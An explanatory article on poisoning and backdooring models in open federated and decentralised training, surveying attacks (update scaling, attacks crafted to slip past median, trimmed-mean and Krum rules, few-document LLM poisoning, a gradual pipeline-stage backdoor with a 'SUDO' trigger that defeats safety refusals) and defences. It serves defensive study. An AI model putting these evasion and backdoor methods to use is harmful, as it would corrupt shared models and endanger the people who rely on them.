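# Defending open federated learning against poisoning: admission control, attribution and detection

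## What is open-membership federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers that belong to different people or organisations, while the training data stay with their owners. Each computer trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. A central service averages the changes from many computers into a new version, which the next batch of computers trains further. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term. The paper, written at Google, was about phones, whose photos and typed messages are good training data but often too private to copy to a data centre.

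A federated network has open membership when strangers may join without vetting. Researchers call the strongest form "permissionless". Open membership can bring together data and hardware that no single organisation owns. It also lets in people who want to damage the model or hide a behaviour in it for later use.

A contributor (also called a client, peer, worker, miner or node in some papers) is any device, person or organisation that sends changes to the shared model. The coordinator collects and combines those changes. It is one server in most systems and a set of validators in some. An update is the change that one contributor proposes in one round of training.

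### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz et al., 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the coordinator selects eligible contributors; a phone, for instance, may qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected contributors download the current model and a training program. Each runs the program on its local data. The coordinator then collects the results, and may stop waiting for slow devices once enough have reported. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model, which the next round uses as its starting point.

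The local training is ordinary gradient descent. A contributor splits its data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, adjusts the model's weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the batch. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move the other way. After one or more passes over its data, the contributor has a new set of weights to send. The coordinator combines these sets by a rule that McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging:

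$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

In this formula $w_{t+1}$ is the shared model after round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of contributors selected for the round, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of weights that contributor $k$ reached by local training. The number $n_k$ counts the training examples contributor $k$ holds, and $N_t$ is the total of those counts over everyone in $S_t$. If all contributors hold equal amounts of data, the rule becomes a plain mean. It is also possible to write it in terms of updates. With $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ as the update from contributor $k$, the same rule reads

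$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, \Delta_k$$

For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and three phones with 100, 100 and 200 examples train it to 0.52, 0.48 and 0.54. Their values are weighted by a quarter, a quarter and a half, so the new average is 0.52. The coordinator sees none of the 400 examples and relies on each contributor to report its own count, $n_k$.

Participants train locally for many steps between exchanges to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a standard method that exchanges gradients at every step. Local training also makes the work harder to check, because each update combines many training steps that the coordinator did not observe.

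Much the same round now serves for training large language models over the internet. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, place federated averaging in one family with DiLoCo, a low-communication method for large models, because in both the participants train alone for a while and synchronise rarely. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, came out of a run of this kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had each contributor take 30 local steps and then send a "pseudo-gradient", which is the starting weights minus the weights it reached, compressed more than 146-fold. The shared model then moves by

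$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the shared model at round $t$, $R$ is the number of contributors whose updates count in that round, $\widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$ is the compressed pseudo-gradient from contributor $r$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. For most of the run $\alpha$ was 1. At that setting the formula is equal-weight federated averaging with the sign of the update reversed, apart from the compression and a rescaling of the individual updates.

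*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company Pluralis Research, departs further from the pattern. It split the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each contributor a copy of one stage, so no contributor held the whole model. Contributors at the same stage trained separately, and every twentieth step Pluralis averaged a rotating 5% of their weights, using only its own machines.

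### Who may join

A consortium, such as a group of hospitals training a diagnostic model under contract, is at the closed end of the range. Avent and colleagues put the typical size at 2 to 100 organisations, all known to the coordinator by name. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had experience of federated learning between organisations, many of them in healthcare or finance. They raised trust between the parties as one obstacle, and the remedies were a central coordinator and legal contracts. One interviewee, from a firm that builds such platforms, thought that the main bottlenecks were often organisational or contractual. A coordinator who suspects a member can contact it directly and has a contract to enforce. The members may still be business competitors, and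 since most of them take part in every round, a single dishonest one has many chances to do harm.

A company's fleet of phones is harder to classify. Avent and colleagues describe populations of a million to ten billion devices, from which the coordinator draws 50 to 5,000 for each round. When they wrote, Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it for its QuickType keyboard and the classifier that recognises "Hey Siri". The company writes the training software, but the eligibility test concerns the phone's battery and network connection, and anyone who can buy the phone can own a participating device. The coordinator does not address phones individually, and a given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, so the coordinator cannot build up a track record that would distinguish a reliable owner from a hostile one.

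Early training runs over the internet used lists of approved contributors. Lidin and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience as whitelisted, meaning that the organisers decided who could contribute. INTELLECT-1 trained a model of 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with at most 14 participating nodes. Consilience has 40 billion weights. A whitelist keeps strangers out without a contract as elaborate as a hospital's.

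Other runs have dropped the list. Lidin and colleagues first opened a smaller run, Templar-1B, to untrusted providers of computing power. Covenant-72B did the same at a much larger scale, training on about 1.1 trillion tokens with updates from at least 70 distinct contributors. On average, 24.4 contributors were active at each step and 16.9 had their updates included in the shared model, since a validator scores the submissions and leaves some out. Agora's public run, which produced the 8.6-billion-weight model Pluralis-8B, drew 330 contributor nodes over 40 days, most of them consumer graphics cards. Turnover was heavy, with 669 joins and 607 departures counted by Avraham and colleagues.

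The claim that anyone may join needs qualifying in both cases. Each Covenant-72B contributor was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, data-centre hardware that most hobbyists can't afford. Agora's hardware requirement was far lower, but its operator checks each applicant's machine and software before admission, can bar an account later, and keeps the first and last stages of the model on its own computers. In both runs, the owner of a suitable machine can take part without being known to the organisers or recommended to them.

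### Private data and assigned data

Strictly speaking, the open language-model runs are not federated learning. Luo and colleagues use "federated learning" only for training in which the data remain with several owners, and "distributed learning" for any training job spread over many machines. When phones or hospitals train a model together, each contributes private data that the coordinator never sees. Covenant-72B's contributors instead supplied hardware, and the organisers told them which parts of a public text collection to train on. The arithmetic of a training round is almost the same in both cases, but who holds the data determines what anyone can check afterwards.

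The coordinator cannot see contributors' private data, so it has nothing to compare an update against. Honest contributors' data also varies widely. Avent and colleagues give the examples of kangaroos, which appear almost only in photographs from Australia and from zoos, and emoji that one group of users types and others do not. An update that pulls the model strongly towards kangaroos could come from an honest user in Perth or from somebody tampering with the model, and the coordinator cannot check the photos to find out. Avent and colleagues also reviewed existing defences against hidden behaviours. Those defences needed close inspection of the training data, a held-out set of similar data, or full control of the training process. A federated network may offer none of these.

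Updates are easier to check when contributors train on assigned data. In Covenant-72B, the validator has access to the same text as the contributors, so it can test whether an update improves the model more on the sender's assigned text than on text chosen at random. Failing this test suggests that the sender copied someone else's work or trained on other data. In principle, a checker with the starting weights, the assigned text and the training program could also repeat the computation and compare the results. It couldn't do this for training on a phone's private messages without reading them.

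Even a perfect repetition of a contributor's computation would establish only that the contributor followed the procedure. The training text could still be bad. Covenant-72B, for example, trained mostly on public web pages written by strangers. A model may also train on assigned data first and on contributors' own data later. Luo and colleagues propose a system in which institutions pool their processors to train a language model on large text collections, then fine-tune it on their own records. The checks that assigning data makes possible in the first phase would not carry over to the second.

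### Poisoning, backdoors, Sybils and secure aggregation

Data poisoning means running the correct training procedure on corrupted data. Suppose a phone's owner types the same false sentence several thousand times. The keyboard app trains as designed, and its update pushes the shared model towards suggesting that sentence to other people.

Model poisoning means sending an update that the correct procedure did not produce. The same owner might replace the app's training code with a script that returns whatever numbers he chooses. This attack is more general than data poisoning, since the script can directly make any change to an update that corrupted data could cause. Avent and colleagues conclude that an effective defence against model poisoning by attackers who can read the model's weights would also stop data poisoning. A defence against data poisoning would not necessarily stop model poisoning.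 Proof that a phone ran the genuine training code does not show what its owner had typed.

Some attackers poison a model to make it worse at everything. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, while the model otherwise performs well. In an example from the same survey, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model recognises ordinary cars correctly, but anyone who knows about the mark can add it to a picture of a green car to make the model call it a bird. The trigger can also be a natural feature, as when an attacker teaches the model that all green cars are birds, without adding a mark. An attacker can plant a backdoor through corrupted data or a fabricated update.

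In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many identities. If a coordinator takes the unweighted mean of updates from a thousand accounts, and one person controls two hundred of them, that person supplies a fifth of the result. A consortium that signs contracts with hospitals faces little risk of this, but an open network needs another way to make it hard for one person to get many accounts.

Secure aggregation protects contributors' privacy but makes poisoning harder to defend against. It is a cryptographic protocol that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. In a simplified example, three phones hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and each pair agrees on a secret random number that one of them adds and the other subtracts. With the secrets 20, 11 and 7, the phones might send 34, −8 and −14. The coordinator can't work out a phone's value from the number it sent, but the three numbers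 add up to 12, as the original values do, so it can still compute the average. If the last phone had started from 4,000 instead of 4, the total would be an absurd 4,008, but the coordinator couldn't tell which phone was responsible. Avent and colleagues list the inability to enforce well-formed inputs as a limitation of existing protocols. Runs on assigned public data can do without secure aggregation because there are no private records to shield. In Covenant-72B, for example, contributors place their updates in online storage whose location every participant can see.

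### When each defence acts

Admission control covers any condition that a contributor must meet before its update counts. One such condition is paying for each identity, which makes two hundred identities expensive. Another is remote attestation, a hardware-backed, signed statement of which software a device is running. A third is verified compute, which is evidence that a contributor has the hardware it claims or that its update came from the prescribed computation.

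Detection-based defences act after the updates arrive, while the coordinator is combining them. They judge an update by its values or by its effect on the model. One large group, robust aggregation, replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. If three contributors propose 0.52, 0.48 and 9.0 for a weight, the mean is about 3.33 and the median is 0.52. But the coordinator has to see the separate values to take a median, and ordinary secure aggregation hides them.

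The coordinator can use attribution after harm appears. Attribution measures what each contributor did to the model, or traces a harmful behaviour back to its source, so that the coordinator can exclude the culprit and perhaps repair the damage. It depends on records of who sent which update. In the original design of federated learning, however, McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, and suggested that contributors could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor.

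## Why is an open network easy to poison?

A contributor to a federated network controls everything that happens on its own machine. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who chooses the training data, the training procedure and its settings, can edit the finished weights before sending them, and can change approach from round to round. The attacker cannot alter the averaging step or anyone else's training. Earlier poisoning research usually assumed an attacker who corrupts a significant share of the training data but leaves the training itself to the victim. In a federated network, an attacker may hold very little data and still have complete control over one of the updates.

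### Hidden training and varied data

The coordinator does not observe local training, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the frameworks of the time did not check whether participants trained correctly. If the network uses secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot see individual updates either.

Even when the coordinator sees each update, honest ones vary too much to give it a clear standard. A phone's copy of the model overfits to its owner's few hundred messages. It learns one person's quirks at the expense of language in general, and it may end up inaccurate and far from the shared model. Averaging many such copies cancels most of the quirks and produces a good model. A coordinator that rejected every unusual update would lose the variety it set up the network to collect, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it has to accept some updates that look bad. Attackers can exploit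 this tolerance because they control their own training. They can add a term to the loss that penalizes unusual updates, and so train for the backdoor and an ordinary appearance together.

Testing the finished model does not reliably reveal poisoning. A large neural network can learn more than its main task, and accuracy on ordinary inputs measures only how well it learned that task. A keyboard model poisoned to suggest a certain brand after one specific sentence can score as well as a clean model unless the test includes that sentence.

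### Cheap entry and repeated chances

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that millions of participants are all honest. Crowd-sourced training frameworks accepted anyone who ran the software, even a modified copy. Some attackers don't need to enrol, because malware on an honest owner's phone gives them the same control.

Training a language model requires stronger hardware, but joining can still be quick. In *Go With The Flow*, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) designed a system for training on volunteers' machines that splits the model into consecutive stages, as in Agora. A newcomer looks up the current leader in a shared directory and reports how much work its machine can handle. The leader periodically admits the candidates with the highest capacity and places them in the busiest stages. Blagoev and colleagues built the system to survive crashes and sudden departures,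 not sabotage. An attacker with a powerful machine would be among the first admitted and would probably be placed in the stage that limits the speed of the whole run.

Attackers also get many attempts. Suppose the coordinator draws $m$ contributors at random for each round from a large population, of whom a fraction $\epsilon$ are malicious. The chance that at least one attacker takes part at some point during $T$ rounds is about

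$$1-(1-\epsilon)^{mT}$$

If one in every thousand contributors is an attacker and each round has 100 contributors, the chance that at least one attacker takes part is 9.5% in a single round and more than 99.99% over a hundred rounds. Training may also continue after people start using the model, so the number of rounds may have no limit.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round. They compare a backdoor to a software vulnerability, which is dangerous even if it is patched later. This standard is generous to the attacker when a company releases only an occasional version of its model, but most of their backdoors lasted much longer than one round.

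### Model replacement

Plain averaging gives some protection. If one contributor in a hundred trains on poisoned data and sends the result unaltered, its update makes up a hundredth of the change to the shared model. Honest training in later rounds tends to erase that contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that attackers who relied on poisoned data alone had to take part often, and that even then the poisoning was very slow.

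An attacker can cancel this dilution by multiplying the update. Suppose the coordinator takes a plain mean of 100 updates. The shared model has weights $w_t$, and the attacker has trained a backdoored version of it with weights $x$. Instead of the true difference, $x - w_t$, the attacker sends

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = 100\,(x - w_t)$$

The coordinator then computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{100}\left[100\,(x - w_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{99}\Delta_k\right] = x + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{99}\Delta_k$$

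Suppose each round adds the average of 100 participants' updates to the shared model, and one attacker multiplies its update by 100. The new shared model is then the attacker's model plus a hundredth of the sum of the 99 honest updates. For example, say a weight is 0.50, the attacker wants it to be 0.53, and the honest updates average 0.001. Sending the true difference of 0.03 would move the weight to only about 0.501, while sending 3.0 moves it to about 0.531.

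The leftover term is small when the model is nearly trained, because the honest updates mostly reflect quirks of each participant's data and largely cancel out. Early in training, the honest updates all move the model towards the same patterns, so their sum is large enough to overwrite the backdoor.

The multiplier an attacker needs depends on its weight in the average. If the coordinator weights updates by the number of training examples, an attacker that overstates its count needs a smaller multiplier. Keeping the weighting secret gives little protection, since an attacker can raise the multiplier round by round and test the shared model each time.

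Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the attack on two tasks, with a multiplier of 100 in both. The first was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, which they divided among 100 simulated contributors. The backdoor made the model label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. The second task was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, for example completing "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

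A single attacker in a single round raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without lowering its accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data alone failed under the same conditions. The backdoors then faded at different speeds. One with a common trigger phrase, which honest users were likely to type, still worked for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last.

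The advantage over data poisoning was also large when attackers took part repeatedly. On the photographs, attackers who made up 1% of contributors did as well as data poisoners who made up 20%. On word prediction, 0.01% of contributors, or about eight people, were enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Matching that with data poisoning would take at least fifty times as many attackers, though the paper is inconsistent about the exact number. The introduction gives 400, while the results section gives 2.5% of contributors, which would be about 2,000.

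*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than a group of attackers submitting backdoored updates over many rounds. The attacker has to wait until the model is nearly finished, and an update a hundred times its normal size is conspicuous if the coordinator can see it. However, smaller multipliers also worked in the 2018 experiments, although they did not replace the model completely.

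### A cap on update size

A coordinator that sees individual updates can shrink the large ones. It measures an update by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries, and applies a cap $M$:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

Updates shorter than $M$ pass unchanged. Longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length $M$, so multiplying an update by 100 gains nothing once it has reached the cap. If $a$ of the $m$ contributors in a round are attackers, together they can move a plain mean by at most $aM/m$. In the example above, a cap of 0.1 would cut the attacker's 3.0 to 0.1 and its effect on the shared weight to 0.001. One attacker would then need 30 rounds to move the weight from 0.50 to 0.53, even if no honest update pulled it back. Under a cap, an attack's success depends on how many of the contributors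 are attackers and how often they return. One person can raise the number of attackers by joining under many identities.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested caps on the norm of each update, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 contributors in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. They assumed that the attacker knew the cap and stayed just within it, and put one attacker into every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A cap of 3 suppressed the backdoor and hardly affected the main task. A cap of 5 was too loose on its own, though adding a little random noise to the weights made up for it. The coordinator therefore needs a good idea of how large honest updates are, and Sun and colleagues don't say how to choose the cap. They also found that the attack weakened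 when attackers made up less than 1% of contributors.

Caps have worked less well on text. According to *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a cap cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 90% to 26%, but left three backdoors in a model of Reddit comments at about 60 to 70%. This may be partly because some text backdoors need only a small change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" in the pasta sentence cut the norm of the update the attacker needed from 53.3 to 26.7. In their test of caps and noise, the attack still worked for some sentences when 50 of the 1,000 contributors in a round were attackers. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much worse at its main task.

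Attackers can also design attacks to work within the cap. *FTA* (2023) presents one that needs much smaller updates than earlier attacks. In tests on image collections, a cap that undermined those earlier attacks had less effect on this one. A cap is still worth having because it prevents the one-round takeover and has little downside. Under secure aggregation, though, the coordinator can't measure individual updates, so it can't tell which ones to shrink. Contributors would have to prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are within the cap, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues considered doing so efficiently an open problem.

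### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A contributor who runs the correct procedure on bad data can't multiply the effect of its update, so the amount of bad data matters more. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a language model required a fixed percentage of its training text. Larger models would then be safer, because they are trained on more text and most attackers could not place enough to make up 0.1% of a very large collection.

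Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs on more or less text.

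They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at all four model sizes, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

The figure of 250 applies to a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to teach and of limited use to an attacker. In smaller tests of other behaviours, Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their proportion. In one test, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the pattern held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Anthropic cautions in its own summary of the study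 that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survives later training on clean data. Models of up to 4 billion weights were trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained on only clean data to become agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. These runs used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times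 as many as the 250-document runs, but the backdoor still sometimes worked in the largest model at a two-hundredth of that dose.

In both studies, one organisation trained each model on a single collection of text. Applying the results to federated training is an inference that is easier to defend for assigned data than for private data. In a run such as Covenant-72B, the public text that the organisers hand out could already contain poisoned pages, and honest contributors would train on them. At the same average length, 250 documents would be about 0.00004% of that run's 1.1 trillion tokens. But Covenant-72B is more than five times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested, and nobody knows how the number of documents required would change with long stretches of local training followed by averaging.

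With private data, the poisoned documents stay on the attacker's machines and affect the shared model only through those machines' updates, which averaging dilutes. In the 2018 experiments, one round of data poisoning by one contributor failed. Souly and colleagues also found that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch, possibly because a model has to be trained on the poison in several successive steps. Both findings suggest that a federated attacker would need more than 250 documents. But Anthropic thinks that the main difficulty for attackers on centralised training is getting their text into the training data. Contributors with private data don't have that difficulty, because they choose the data themselves and can train on it as often as they like.

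### One stage of a split model

Pipeline training splits a model between contributors, so none of them holds the whole model. This might seem to make backdoors harder to plant. The machine with the first stage reads the text and passes intermediate values to the machine with the second, and so on until the last stage produces the output. A contributor in the middle sees neither the text nor the output.

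Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker who controls one middle stage of a model can plant a backdoor. They split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model that already refuses most harmful requests, into four stages of four layers each. Four machines jointly fine-tuned the model on Finance-Instruct-500k, a set of example conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt ended with "SUDO".

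Before the joint training, the attacker took a public copy of the same model and trained only its second stage to produce the backdoor, leaving the other three unchanged. During the joint training, the attacker added the difference between the trained stage and the original to the real second stage, a tenth at a time.

Ersoy and colleagues measured alignment as the share of harmful prompts to which the model gave a safe reply, as classified by another model, Llama Guard 3 8B. Alignment was 80% after fine-tuning without an attack, so the finance training had weakened the refusals somewhat. After the attack, alignment was 6% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model behaved much as it did after clean fine-tuning.

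Ersoy and colleagues also compared the gradual attack with one that added the whole change at the start. Adding everything at once caused a large jump in the validation loss (the model's error on held-out finance examples), which anyone watching the run could notice. The gradual attack barely changed the loss. They then trained both models further on safe replies to harmful requests. This removed the backdoor from the model that had received it all at once, but the gradual backdoor still succeeded on more than 60% of harmful prompts.

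Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from the company where two of the researchers work, concludes that checks based on how well the model is learning may provide no security against such an attack. The experiment supports this for validation loss. Ersoy and colleagues used one small model and one dataset, and did not test any defence designed to find the backdoor. They expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too, where contributors could also poison the sample answers that others train on, but they did not test this.

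The attacker needs the original model and must know where the stages begin and end. The model is easy to get when strangers train an openly available model together. An attacker who can't predict which stage the network will assign could prepare a change for every possible stage, with extra work.

This attack would be harder against a model trained from scratch, because the attacker would have no capable starting model on which to prepare the change. Agora trained from scratch, and it also averaged the weights of several contributors at each stage. Averaging with honest copies should dilute the change, but the attacker in the experiment was the only holder of the second stage. Agora also kept the first and last stages on the operator's own machines, but that alone would not stop an attacker who needs only a middle stage.

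## Can bad updates be detected when they arrive?

A coordinator that sees each update separately can compare the updates with one another, or with its own reference, and limit the effect of any that look wrong. This works well against crude attacks, but attackers who know the comparison method can often craft updates that pass it. Updates from honest contributors with unusual data may fail it.

### Rules for combining updates

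A plain mean is vulnerable to model replacement. Norm clipping, which caps the size of each update, prevents that, but the coordinator still averages the attackers' updates with the rest. Other rules discard some of the values. Researchers call these rules Byzantine-robust because they use "Byzantine" for a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

Suppose $m$ contributors send updates in a round, $a$ of them are attackers, and $\Delta_{kj}$ is the change that contributor $k$ proposes to weight $j$. The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately:

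$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{median}(\Delta_{1j}, \Delta_{2j}, \dots, \Delta_{mj})$$

The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. The coordinator sorts the $m$ proposed values, drops the $\beta$ smallest and the $\beta$ largest, and averages the rest. With $\Delta_{(i)j}$ as the $i$-th smallest value,

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{m-2\beta}\sum_{i=\beta+1}^{m-\beta}\Delta_{(i)j}$$

Krum compares whole updates. For each update $\Delta_k$, the coordinator finds the set $N_k$ of the $m-a-2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

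$$s_k = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_i \rVert_2^2$$

It then applies only the update with the smallest $s_k$. The reasoning is that even if this update comes from an attacker, it must lie close to many honest ones and so can't do much harm. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the selected updates. Bulyan uses Krum to choose a set of updates and then, for each weight, averages the values nearest the median.

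A coordinator with some clean data can set its own standard. In a method called FLTrust, as Jiang, Shen and colleagues explain in *FedGuard* (2025), the coordinator keeps a small trusted dataset, computes an update from it, and gives each contributor a trust score according to how well the two updates agree in direction. The usual measure of such agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

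$$\cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert_2}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the coordinator's own update. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Most of these rules need an honest majority. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, list the conditions for their guarantees, where $a$ of $m$ contributors are attackers and $\beta$ is the number of values trimmed from each end: $a \le \beta < m/2$ for the trimmed mean, $a < (m-2)/2$ for Krum and $a \le (m-3)/4$ for Bulyan. With 100 contributors, these allow up to 49, 48 and 24 attackers. The median also fails once attackers outnumber honest contributors. According to Jiang and colleagues, FLTrust can tolerate a hostile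 majority of up to about 60%, because it judges updates against trusted data. Norm clipping has no such threshold, and the damage attackers can do grows steadily with their share.

The rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another or, in FLTrust's case, resemble the coordinator's. The more honest data vary, the further an attacker can stray without standing out. The guarantees are weaker than they sound, too. For the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues give an error of the order of

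$$\frac{a}{m\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

when each contributor has $n$ training examples. The expression leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, which can make the difference between a good model and a useless one. It also applies only when the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it has a single, steep-sided valley. Neural networks do not have losses of that shape.

### One weight and ten contributors

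An example with a single weight shows how the rules differ. Seven honest contributors propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, so the honest mean and median are both 1.1. Three attackers want to pull the result down. They can all send −100 or all send 0.8.

| Rule | Each attacker sends −100 | Each attacker sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −29.23 | 1.01 |
| Mean with a cap of 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
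| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 3$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum, $a = 3$ | 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 (tied) | 0.8 or 0.9 (tied) |

The value −100 ruins the mean but moves the median only to 0.95, because the median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. The attackers can therefore cause the same shift by sending 0.8, which lies within the honest range. A coordinator that rejected 0.8 as suspicious would also reject an honest contributor.

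Against this quieter attack, the plain mean is closer to 1.1 than the median is. Krum does worse when the attackers send 0.8 than when they send −100, because identical values have zero distance between them and so score well. If the attackers send 0.79 instead, the tie disappears and Krum returns 0.8.

The trimmed mean also depends on a good guess at the number of attackers, which nobody knows in an open network. If the coordinator expects two attackers and sets $\beta = 2$, one value of −100 remains after trimming and the result is −15.83. If it sets $\beta$ much too high, it discards honest contributions unnecessarily.

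### Attacks designed around the rules

Moving one weight from 1.1 to 0.95 does little harm, but a model has many weights, and attackers can shift all of them in every round. Fang and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker estimates, each round, whether each weight would rise or fall without interference, then chooses false updates that push the combined result as far as possible in the opposite direction.

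The attacker targets the median and the trimmed mean by sending values just beyond the honest extremes. To target Krum, the attacker prepares one false update and surrounds it with near-copies, so that it has close neighbours. If Krum would still not select the false update, the attacker halves the update's size and checks again. An attacker that can't see other people's updates can estimate their range from the honest updates its own devices would have sent.

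Fang and colleagues simulated 100 contributors with unevenly divided data and gave the attacker control of 20. They assumed that the coordinator knew this number, which helped the defence. In the runs described here, the attacker saw only the data held by its own 20 contributors. On handwritten digits, the error rate of a small neural network rose from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median, and from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean. On images of colorectal tissue, the error rate under the trimmed mean rose from 17% to 69%.

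In the digit experiment, Krum's error stayed at about 10% under two cruder attacks, in which the 20 devices either sent random values drawn to resemble real updates or trained on false labels. Testing Krum against these attacks alone would have made it look safe. Fang and colleagues also tried discarding updates that raised the loss on a validation set. This stopped the attack they had designed for the trimmed mean, but not the one for Krum.

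In 2021 Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr published a stronger attack. It starts from the mean $\bar\Delta$ of the honest updates that the attacker can see and moves away from it in a harmful direction $u$:

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = \bar\Delta + \gamma u$$

The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that still gets past the coordinator's rule. A later paper, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), explains that this attack beats the one by Fang and colleagues because it finds the largest usable $\gamma$, while the older attack uses a smaller one, and because it fits the direction $u$ to the dataset.

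A variant called Min-Max does not depend on the coordinator's rule. The attacker increases $\gamma$ only as long as the false update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_k \lVert \Delta_{\text{attacker}} - \Delta_k \rVert_2 \;\le\; \max_{i,k} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_k \rVert_2$$

In the example with one weight, the lowest and highest honest values are 0.6 apart. An attacker who uses Min-Max to move down from the mean of 1.1 therefore chooses 0.8, the lowest value within 0.6 of the highest honest value.

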